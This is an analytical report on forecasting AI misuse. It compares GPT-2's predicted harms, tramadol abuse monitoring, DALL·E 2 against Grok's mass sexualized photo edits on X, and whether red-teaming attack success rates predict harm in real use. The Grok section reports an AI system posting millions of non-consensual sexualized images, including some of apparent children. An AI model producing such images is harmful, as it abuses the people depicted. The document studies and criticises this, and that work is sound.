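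Researchers also disagree about why deceptive deepfakes were not more common. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false content was already cheap to produce, and that the hard part is getting it to people who will believe it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden deception could get them into legal trouble and damage their reputations. If these risks are the main deterrent, they should deter anonymous foreign operators less, since those operators have little reputation to lose.

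The 2024 elections only partly test OpenAI's forecast, which was about text, because a news article written by a language model may look like any other article and so never enter a database.

### Errors of kind, timing and scale

A forecast of misuse can name the wrong activities, expect the right ones too early or too late, or misjudge how common they will be. OpenAI made all three errors, but for different types of misuse:

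| Misuse | On the 2019 list? | What followed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political disinformation | Yes | Well-documented campaigns years later, using better models | Timing, and scale (too high) |
| Spam | Yes | Medical promotions written with GPT-3 | Scale (probably too low) |
| Racist role-play and sexual stories involving children | No | Both found in GPT-3's use | Kind |
| Low-grade content made for money | No | Probably the most disruptive use by 2024, in Clark's view | Kind |

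A forecast can get the total amount of misuse nearly right and still be wrong about each type. Suppose a developer predicts 100 cases of political misuse, 10 of spam and none of abusive role-play, then finds 10 political cases, 60 of spam and 50 of role-play. The total is 120 against a forecast of 110, a multiplicative error of only 1.09×. But the political forecast was wrong by 10× and the spam forecast by 6×, and the role-play error can't be calculated as a ratio because the forecast was zero. The developer would have hired too many experts on propaganda and might have had no classifier for role-play.

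OpenAI never predicted any numbers, so its errors of scale can't be calculated this way. The only evidence of when it expected the misuse is how it acted and what its staff recalled later. Clark writes that the team had seen the dangers on the 2019 list as imminent, and that all of them did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems.

The timing mattered because OpenAI could delay access to this technology only briefly. By August 2019, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged some of them. He estimates that training a similar model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024.

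## Tramadol: a forecast of drug abuse tested after sale

OpenAI's early forecasts listed kinds of misuse but gave no rates. US drug regulators had a rate to work with when they considered tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in 1994. The drug had been on sale in Germany since 1977, and European experience suggested about 1.5 cases of abuse per 100,000 patients, according to *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol*, a 1996 report in Oncology NEWS International. The regulators let doctors prescribe tramadol from 1995 without the extra controls that apply to most other opioids, on condition that an independent committee monitored abuse. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) imposed controls in 2014.

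### Testing a drug's potential for abuse

US law sorts drugs that people might abuse into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The others allow medical use, under restrictions that generally loosen from II to V. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a schedule based partly on tests done before approval, and its *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) describes how companies should run those tests.

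Researchers first check whether the drug, or anything the body turns it into, acts on the brain. If so, they test it on animals. In one test, an animal learns to press one lever after receiving a known drug of abuse and another after receiving an inactive substance. If it presses the first lever at least 80% of the time after receiving the new drug, the two drugs probably feel alike. Other tests measure whether animals will work to get the new drug.

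If these tests or ordinary clinical trials show warning signs, such as euphoria, the company will probably have to run a trial in people who take similar drugs for pleasure but aren't dependent on them. Each volunteer first takes a placebo and a known drug of abuse, usually without knowing which is which, and rates how much they like each on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Only those whose two ratings differ by at least 15 points go on to the main trial. In that trial, they take a placebo, the known drug and at least three doses of the new one on separate occasions. The highest dose is usually two or three times the largest medical dose, presumably because people who want to get high take more than a doctor would prescribe.

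Researchers interpret the ratings by comparing them with those for the known drug. If experienced users like a new opioid much less than morphine, it is probably less attractive to them. But everyone in the trial already enjoys such drugs, so the ratings can't show how many patients would, or how many other people will seek the drug once it is on sale.

The results can also depend on how people take the drug. Most of tramadol's opioid effect comes from M1, a substance that the liver makes from it, and injected tramadol produces less M1. *A Systematic Review of Laboratory Evidence for the Abuse Potential of Tramadol* (Dunn, Bergeria and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which injected morphine raised ratings of liking and feeling high but injected tramadol raised neither. In another trial, volunteers swallowed up to 700 mg of tramadol, far more than a normal dose, and liked it about as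 much as oxycodone, a strong opioid. The review of tramadol's abuse potential in *Abuse liability, behavioral pharmacology, and physical-dependence potential of opioids in humans* (Epstein, Preston and Jasinski, 2006) still included only one human trial of the swallowed drug. The human trials available in 1994 had therefore probably used injections, although the product was a tablet.

### The 1994 decision

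FDA advisers met to discuss tramadol's abuse potential on 3 August 1994. Laboratory, clinical and European evidence all suggested a low risk. *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone* (Adams, Breiner and colleagues, 2006) explains that the advisers also considered the harm that restricting the drug could do. Doctors often undertreat pain and are less likely to prescribe a painkiller if it is a controlled substance, so scheduling tramadol unnecessarily would have left some patients in pain.

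*The evaluation of the abuse liability of drugs* (1990) had already proposed a similar compromise. It concluded that even self-administration, generally considered the most valid test, "rarely predicts the extent of abuse of a specific drug". It suggested that regulators might do better to let companies sell a new drug without restrictions but with mandatory monitoring, and to make the final decision once they had better data.

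The committee monitoring tramadol (brand name Ultram) could recommend scheduling to the FDA immediately if it found high rates of abuse. *A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse* (Cicero, Adams and colleagues, 1999) describes the committee's task as detecting "unexpectedly high levels of abuse", a phrase that doesn't specify how high the rate had to be. Ultram's manufacturer, Ortho-McNeil, paid for the committee's work.

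### What the committee counted

The committee collected cases mainly from the FDA's MedWatch system, through which doctors and others can report problems with a drug, and from a network of addiction specialists whom it asked to report any abuse they came across. By 1996 it had about 150 of these informants, including directors of methadone clinics, and it also followed about 35 internet discussion groups for recreational drug users. To calculate the rate of abuse, it estimated how many patients had been prescribed tramadol. It tracked sales and prescribing by postal code because it expected abuse to appear in small areas.

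Atlanta accounted for 13 of the first 75 cases. The committee visited and found that 12 of the 13 were patients with a known history of opiate abuse, whose doctors had given them tramadol as a "nonaddictive" alternative. It told the company's sales staff to make clear to doctors that the drug had a low potential for abuse, but not zero. Reports from Atlanta then fell sharply, and Theodore Cicero, who led the committee, thought the visit had worked. The visit may have helped, but an area singled out for an unusually high count will often have a lower count next time anyway.

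Nationally, the rate peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients during the first 18 months, which Cicero and colleagues describe as a period of experimentation. It then declined, and stayed below one per 100,000 in the last 18 months of the three-year study. The European figure of 1.5, taken as the forecast, was too low by a factor of about 1.3 at the peak and too high by a factor of more than 1.5 later. Cicero and colleagues concluded that the decision not to schedule tramadol had been right.

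They also found that 97% of the cases involved people with a history of substance abuse. The share could be this high partly because the committee asked addiction specialists, who mostly meet people with such a history. If three quarters of the people abusing tramadol had one, and the committee was 11 times as likely to hear about them as about the rest, 97% of its cases would involve people with a history of substance abuse. *The Investigation of Tramadol Dependence with No History of Substance Abuse* reports that in China, where tramadol was also uncontrolled at first, non-medical use spread among adolescents as well as opiate addicts.

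### How many cases the committee missed

A critique on MDedge, a medical news site, points out that voluntary reports miss many cases, that the informants didn't see a representative sample of patients, and that only 49% of the committee's surveys came back. The program classified 454 reports as abuse in three years. The Drug Abuse Warning Network, a federal survey of hospital emergency departments, recorded 645 abuse-related visits involving tramadol in 1995 alone, according to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013). The two sources defined abuse differently, but the comparison suggests the committee heard about only a fraction of the cases.

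*An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram* (Woody, Senay and colleagues, 2003) compared 681 reports that reached the manufacturer unprompted with 242 that the committee had requested from specialists. The requests increased the number of known abuse cases. If the European figure also relied on voluntary reports, it may be close to the American one only because similar systems miss a similar proportion of cases.

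The committee also ran a study that didn't depend on anyone filing a report. Adams and colleagues enrolled 11,352 patients with chronic pain and interviewed them by phone up to nine times over a year. They counted a patient as a possible abuser if the answers showed several warning signs, such as raising the dose without a doctor's approval or being unable to stop.

| Drug | Positive at least once in the year | Positive more than once |
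|---|---|---|
| NSAIDs (such as ibuprofen) | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Tramadol | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hydrocodone (an opioid) | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The 2.7% for tramadol is 2,700 per 100,000 patients, while even a full year at the surveillance program's peak monthly rate would give only about 24. But people hardly ever abuse NSAIDs, so most of the positives for those drugs were presumably false alarms, and most of tramadol's may have been too. Tramadol's rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than the NSAID rate, which was not a statistically significant difference. With about 4,000 patients starting on each drug, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from zero to roughly 0.9 points, or 900 per 100,000.

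The study is therefore good evidence that pain patients misused tramadol less than hydrocodone, but it could not test a forecast of 1.5 per 100,000. It also excluded anyone whose doctor thought they had a current substance abuse problem, although the surveillance program had found nearly all its cases among people with a history of substance abuse.

### From 1998 to scheduling in 2014

After Ultram, the FDA approved generic versions, combinations with other drugs and extended-release tablets. When generics arrived, the committee surveyed 309 drug abuse experts and 100 police agencies every quarter and found no increase in abuse. By 2007, tramadol was the third most prescribed opioid, after hydrocodone and oxycodone.

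The DEA received four petitions to schedule tramadol in October and November 2005. Its 2013 proposal cites several measures that had risen:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits for non-medical use | 4,849 (2004) | 16,251 (2010) | 3.4× |
| Cases reported to poison centres | 3,769 (2004) | 12,424 (2011) | 3.3× |
| People who had ever used it non-medically | 994,000 (2002) | 2,614,000 (2011) | 2.6× |
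| Deaths involving tramadol in Florida | 106 (2003) | 379 (2011) | 3.6× |
| Seized samples containing tramadol | 82 (2000) | 1,806 (2012) | 22× |

Part of this growth came from wider prescribing. Poison-centre cases rose 2.6-fold between 2004 and 2008, but cases per 100,000 prescriptions rose only 1.7-fold, from 22 to 37, so prescriptions must have grown by about half. Emergency visits per 100,000 prescriptions stayed between 28.4 and 33.9 from 2004 to 2007, then jumped to 45.8 in 2008, after the petitions.

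Some of the measures also cover more than abuse. The emergency figures include patients who took too much of their own prescription, and the number of people who have ever used a drug non-medically tends to rise as long as new people try it. Drug seizures may be undercounted, because tramadol was legal to possess without special controls in most states and the DEA suspects that many laboratories didn't report it. Gilbert and Houck (2014) note in *DEA Controls Tramadol as a Schedule IV Controlled Substance* that at least ten states had introduced their own controls before the federal government did.

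In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services recommended placing tramadol in Schedule IV. The rule took effect on 18 August 2014, almost nine years after the petitions. In *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), the DEA relied on both laboratory evidence and data on actual abuse. At doses above the medical range, tramadol could produce rewarding effects similar to morphine's. The DEA judged its abuse potential similar to that of propoxyphene, a weaker opioid already in Schedule IV.

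### Whether the forecast was wrong

Tests before approval ranked tramadol below stronger opioids, and the ranking proved correct. In 2008 its rate of emergency visits per prescription was between those of codeine (40.2) and propoxyphene (62.7), and well below those of oxycodone, hydrocodone and morphine. A drug can rank below morphine and still belong in Schedule IV, so the DEA could accept the ranking and reverse the earlier decision not to control tramadol.

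The forecast rate of 1.5 cases of abuse per 100,000 patients is harder to judge. It matched what the committee counted, but the committee probably missed most cases. The later figures can't replace that count because they measure emergency visits per 100,000 prescriptions (45.8), not cases of abuse per 100,000 patients. No single measure covers the whole period from the first users to the later market. The emergency survey changed its methods in 2003, and the DEA warns against comparing results across that change.

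The forecast was therefore probably wrong even for the first users, since the early rate seems to have been too low from the start. Abuse per prescription then appears to have risen by a further factor of about 1.5 by 2008. The total number of cases grew faster than abuse per prescription because doctors prescribed the drug more.

How much people abuse tramadol depends on which other opioids they can get. Cicero reported in 1996 that heroin users in the north-eastern United States had tried tramadol, ranked it very low and wouldn't buy it on the street. Dunn and colleagues report that abuse is generally low in countries where many other opioids are available, but often a problem where restrictions on those drugs make tramadol the main painkiller. In Egypt and other African countries, studies have found abuse rates as high as 8.8% among adolescents and 12.3% among young adults. A liking score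 from one American laboratory could not have predicted the level of abuse in both kinds of country.

### Do liking scores predict abuse?

*Positive subjective measures in abuse liability studies and real-world nonmedical use* (2015) compared published trial ratings for a range of drugs with national surveys of non-medical use. It controlled for how often doctors prescribed each drug, whether it was an opioid, and its schedule. A drug that scored five points lower on "overall drug liking" had a rate of lifetime non-medical use 0.25 percentage points lower. The average rate was 2.21%, so this is a reduction of about 11%, but the standard error implies a range from about 2% to 21%.

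Participants' ratings of how much they liked the drug at the moment and how high they felt had weaker associations that were not statistically significant. The FDA's guidance uses momentary liking to select volunteers and requires a rating within two hours of the drug's expected peak. Volunteers' behaviour in the laboratory can also differ from their ratings. In the one human self-administration trial that Dunn and colleagues found, volunteers liked tramadol less than oxycodone but worked slightly harder for it, earning 70% of the highest tramadol dose and 60% of the highest oxycodone dose.

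Epstein and colleagues concluded that animal and human tests of tramadol largely agreed and that both had predictive value. But they compared the tests with case reports and post-approval monitoring data, which may have undercounted abuse and so made low laboratory scores look more accurate than they were. *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse* is more cautious and says it is unclear how liking a drug relates directly to actual abuse. The evidence supports using these trials to rank drugs, but not to estimate how many people will abuse one.

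### Applying the design to a model release

An AI developer could copy the main parts of this arrangement: a forecast stated as a rate, a fixed denominator, an independent monitor and a trigger for reconsidering the release. Adversarial testing, like a liking trial, can show what happens when someone tries to misuse a product, but not how many people will try. The developer's usage logs would give a monitor a much better count of misuse than Cicero's committee could get from volunteers' reports. Before release, the developer could also set a numerical trigger, such as a harmful-request rate of twice the forecast in a random sample of conversations, and a deadline for responding.

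## Two image generators: DALL·E 2 and Grok

What people do with an image generator depends heavily on how a company offers it, just as tramadol abuse depended on which other opioids people could get. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to a small group in April 2022 and reported very few violations of its rules. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let users of X, Musk's social network, edit photographs with its chatbot Grok. In less than two weeks, Grok posted an estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualized images.

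### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI first gave access to DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* describes filters on written requests and uploaded pictures, limits on how many images a user could make at once, and human review of questionable results. OpenAI prohibited violent, adult and political images, and describes technical measures to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. During the preview, it asked users not to share realistic images that included faces, a rule it relaxed in June.

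Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, when OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved. The confirmed share was therefore below about 0.015%, or 15 per 100,000. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than about 450 confirmed violations.

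The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* gives the 0.05% as a share of all generated images, but Jang's total counts only images that users downloaded or shared. Jang doesn't say who raised the flags. OpenAI had an automated detection system, and OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that early users flagged sensitive images too, so the flags may have come from both.

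Confirmed flags give only a lower bound on violations. People who deliberately make a prohibited image have no reason to report it, and other users can't report an image they never see. An automated system mostly catches the kinds of violations its designers expected. If flags caught one violation in ten, a confirmed share of 0.015% would mean a true share of 0.15%. If they caught one in 100, the true share would be 1.5%. The flagged share of 0.05% is not a lower bound, because reviewers did not confirm most of the flags.

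The figures also don't measure the harmful-request rate, because requests that the filters blocked produced no images. If 1% of requests had sought prohibited images and the filters had stopped 99% of them, about 0.01% of the resulting images would have broken the rules.

By September 2022, OpenAI had dropped the waiting list, and OpenAI (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day. At the preview's rate, that many images would produce fewer than 300 confirmed violations a day. But the preview's users were people OpenAI trusted, and they lost hard-to-get access if they broke a rule. Later users could just sign up, so the preview's users were a poor sample of them.

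### Editing strangers' photographs on X

Grok has a public account on X. Users can reply to a photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited picture in the same thread. With a single reply, a user could make and spread a fake sexual image of someone. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that this used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else.

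Grok's editing feature was introduced on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

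In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, the user asked for an image.

### Why the estimates of sexualized images differ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualized, and that 101 of those probably showed children. At the same rates, the 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualized images, about 23,000 of them of children. Conger and colleagues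 used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images were sexualized images of women.

Chance can't explain the gap, since random sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. Much of it comes from who was in the pictures. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's 3 million images showed women, and Bouchaud's figures allow the same comparison:

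| Estimate | What it counts | Share of Grok's images | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, 1–7 January | Sexual images of women | at least 41% | at least 41% |
| CCDH, 11 days from 29 December | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% | roughly 40% |
| Bouchaud, 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | about 43% |

The three estimates nearly agree for women. The rest of the images in CCDH's total must mostly show men, because CCDH estimates that less than 1% of the sexualized images show children. Bouchaud found a smaller share of men, perhaps because that sample ended before jokes about putting men in bikinis had spread.

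Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it showed sexual poses or sexual fluids. An ordinary beach picture would count the same as a picture of a stranger stripped and posed. CCDH also didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph or showed a person Grok had invented, or whether users had edited pictures of themselves or of someone else. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

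A count of only non-consensual images can be far lower than a count of all sexualized images. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated about one non-consensual image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. CCDH's estimate works out to 190 sexualized images a minute. The two estimates cover different periods, and Copyleaks may have seen only part of the traffic, so we can't infer from the 190-fold difference what fraction of CCDH's images lacked consent.

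The estimate for children is the least certain. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier error also matters much more here than for the 65%. Unless people check each flagged image, a tool that mistakes one image in 400 for a sexualized image of a child would account for about 50 of the 101. Bouchaud, who examined the youngest-looking cases by hand, found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third as many as CCDH. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, and its definition doesn't determine whether an image is illegal.

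These estimates cover only images posted on X. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child abuse imagery online, found that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. No one outside the company can count what users made privately in that app.

### What the restrictions changed

On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its app and website continued to make sexual images.

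To measure what remained on X, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Of these, 51,477 contained an image Grok had made, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

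The 65% and 3% figures don't show how much the restrictions reduced the harmful share, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted swimwear regardless of what the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues required both an explicit request and a matching result. The 3% may also be too low, because moderation may have removed the pictures from some of the 1,436 conversations where they were missing. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

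The percentage also depends on the total used. Those 1,526 conversations were 3% of the conversations with images but only 0.07% of all the Grok conversations the researchers collected. Images had become a small part of Grok's public use, appearing in about 2% of the collected conversations, whereas at least a quarter of the mentions in Bouchaud's study had asked for one. One study counted requests and the other finished images, but we would expect a tenfold difference if the paywall had turned most casual users away.

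The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of them produced 20% of the cases. Banning those nine would have removed that share of the abuse in the sample, unless they opened new accounts.

### The company's position and the investigations

X at first held users responsible. TechSpot quotes a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a man in South Carolina in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first lawsuit against a user. At the time, xAI was itself being sued by plaintiffs who held the company responsible.

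Virginia and Oregon filed two more lawsuits on 23 November. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. No court has yet decided whether Virginia's allegations are true.

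The main official investigations are also unfinished. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed it as open in October. By then, Ofcom had begun deciding whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X changed how it blocks pornography from under-18s. Before Ofcom can find against X, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond. The European Commission had also not ruled by 3 December in its investigation under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The EU's separate ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

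### What xAI could have forecast

The kind of misuse was predictable. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. All the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. Deeptrace had found 7,964 videos seven months earlier, and the pornographic share was the same then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

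The 96% figure is less reliable. Deeptrace searched Google for deepfake pornography sites by name, but on YouTube it counted only channels devoted to deepfakes, so it probably missed more of the harmless videos than of the pornographic ones. If it found only a tenth of the harmless videos, the pornographic share would fall to about 69%. Making a deepfake also took effort in 2019. One service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, which would put off anyone who just wanted to make a joke. A free editor that works from one picture also attracts people who want to restore a family portrait, so a forecaster should have expected its pornographic share to be below 96%.

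Deeptrace's videos would still have been a much better reference class for Grok's first weeks than DALL·E 2's preview. Against the Times's 41%, a forecast of 96% based on the videos is too high by a factor of at most 2.3, while a forecast of 0.015% based on the preview is too low by a factor of at least 2,700. Some of the second error comes from comparing confirmed rule violations with a broader category of sexualized images. Neither forecast would have been close to the narrower share that Fontana and colleagues measured after the restrictions. The first is about 32 times too high, and the second is about 200 times too low.

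The number of images was harder to predict than their content, but the Deeptrace report contained a warning about that too. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women, launched on 23 June 2019. Four days later, a critical news article brought its website so much traffic that the site went down within a day. The app had 95,464 active users that month, and its creators said they had "greatly underestimated" demand. X had far more users than DeepNude, and the publicity there came from X's owner.

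Other companies had anticipated the problem. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, published in September 2025 for a video generator, lists non-consensual use of a person's likeness as a risk and describes restricting uploads of images that show realistic people. According to Vergnolle, X left Grok out of all three annual risk reports it had published under the Digital Services Act. One of those reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to assess Grok because Grok was part of X's service or closely tied to it.

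### How the product shaped its use

The two releases differed in almost every choice that affects who makes which images:

| Design choice | DALL·E 2 preview | Grok on X, late December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Trusted users, then up to 1,000 a week from a waiting list | All X users, at no charge |
| Real people | Upload filters and measures against realistic faces | Edits to photographs in other people's posts |
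| Publicity | Users chose whether to share an image | Grok posted each image publicly |
| Sexual content | Prohibited and filtered | Available on request, with a "spicy mode" since August |

The two products differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each choice mattered. The events on X are more informative because xAI changed a few things while the rest stayed the same. Use rose 14-fold around Musk's post with no change in price, although the editing feature was so new that some growth would have come anyway. Each public result also showed everyone reading the thread what Grok would do and how to ask for it. Charging money then sharply reduced the number of images, but it may not have reduced the harmful share, since people determined to make harmful images may be more willing to pay than people who want a joke.

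Filters alone would have had difficulty catching these requests. Fontana and colleagues found that 60% of the abusive conversations involved making clothes more revealing, and three quarters combined at least two kinds of change. One user asked Grok to unbutton or open the denim shirt worn by the person in the picture. Blocking edits to photographs of real people would have prevented most of this abuse without judging each request, but it would also have blocked the family portraits.

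xAI could have learned a good deal from a small trial before opening the feature to everyone. If 41% of images were sexualized, a random sample of 100 would usually contain between 31 and 51 of them. But the trial would have needed ordinary X users replying to each other in public, because a private test with trusted users might have looked much like DALL·E 2's preview.

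## Adversarial testing as a predictor of harm in use

A trial of the kind xAI could have run needs members of the public, so a developer that hasn't yet shown its model to outsiders depends more on adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model cause harm. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but developers also use the scores to judge whether a new model is safer than the last one. In June 2026, OpenAI compared such scores with how often its models produced prohibited content after release, and the scores predicted those rates poorly.

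### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a person or another model judges successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as how much they know about the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

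A high success rate can also be uninformative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, so its results can't be used to tell them apart.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives the results of one test by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. Testers can also measure effort in time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak,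 a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

Adversarial testing therefore estimates the chance of harm given an attacker of some skill and effort. A forecast of use also needs the number of such attackers, $N$, and the number of attempts each makes, $a$. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

$$\text{expected harmful outputs} = N\,a\,p.$$

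If $p$ is 1% and each attacker makes 20 attempts, 50 attackers would obtain about 10 harmful outputs and 5,000 would obtain about 1,000, but the test result is the same in both cases. Risk models for hacking, such as the one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), include the number of attackers and the number of attempts. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) adds that both numbers depend on whether attackers adopt AI.

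For everyday misuse, a developer can estimate demand from chat logs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests in the same category. The paper's example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and the public WildChat conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the expected rate of unrefused requests is about six times as high for hate (6.9 per 100,000 requests) as for self-harm (1.1 per 100,000).

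An estimate of harm in use based on adversarial testing will be too high if the test prompts are harder for the model to refuse than real requests, and it leaves out harmful responses to harmless requests.

### Challenging Prompts and actual use

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts should suit forecasting better than most adversarial tests, because they come from real conversations. OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared scores on these prompts with how often prohibited content appeared in ChatGPT's responses after release. They covered nine categories of content and three successive model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, and then to GPT-5.4.

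In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The scores got the direction right in 7 of those 13, about what one would expect from tossing a coin. Replaying ordinary past conversations to the new model got 12 right. Two categories account for five of the six errors:

| Model | Violent wrongdoing: failures on the test | Violent wrongdoing: rate in use, per 100,000 responses | Extremism: failures on the test | Extremism: rate in use, per 100,000 responses |
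|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 0.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violence or related crimes, failures on the test more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but the rate in use fell by 44%. The test score and the rate in use also moved in opposite directions at each of the next two releases, although the second change in use was too small to count among the 13.

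The extremism category covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. No model failed the test, so the scores predicted no change, but the rate in use rose, fell and rose again. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 must reflect very few cases, so the size of the first increase is uncertain. But a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000 conversations would be roughly 30 cases, so the problem did occur in use despite a test score of 0%.

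Williams and colleagues count these three ties as errors. Excluding extremism, the scores were right in 7 of 10 cases. Coin tosses would be right at least that often about 17% of the time, so the results don't show whether the test has any predictive value.

Even when a test score moved in the right direction, its size could be a poor guide to the rate of harm in use. Scores for hate moved in the same direction as the rate of hate in use at all three releases. But GPT-5.1 failed 15.9% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 only 5.7%, while their rates in use were almost the same, at 38.0 and 39.0 per 100,000.

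The comparison covers ordinary ChatGPT use by people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats and traffic from business software, so it may miss people who want to hide what they are doing. The Challenging Prompts might be better at predicting whether those people succeed in misusing the model than at predicting the rates in this comparison.

### Turning scores into rates

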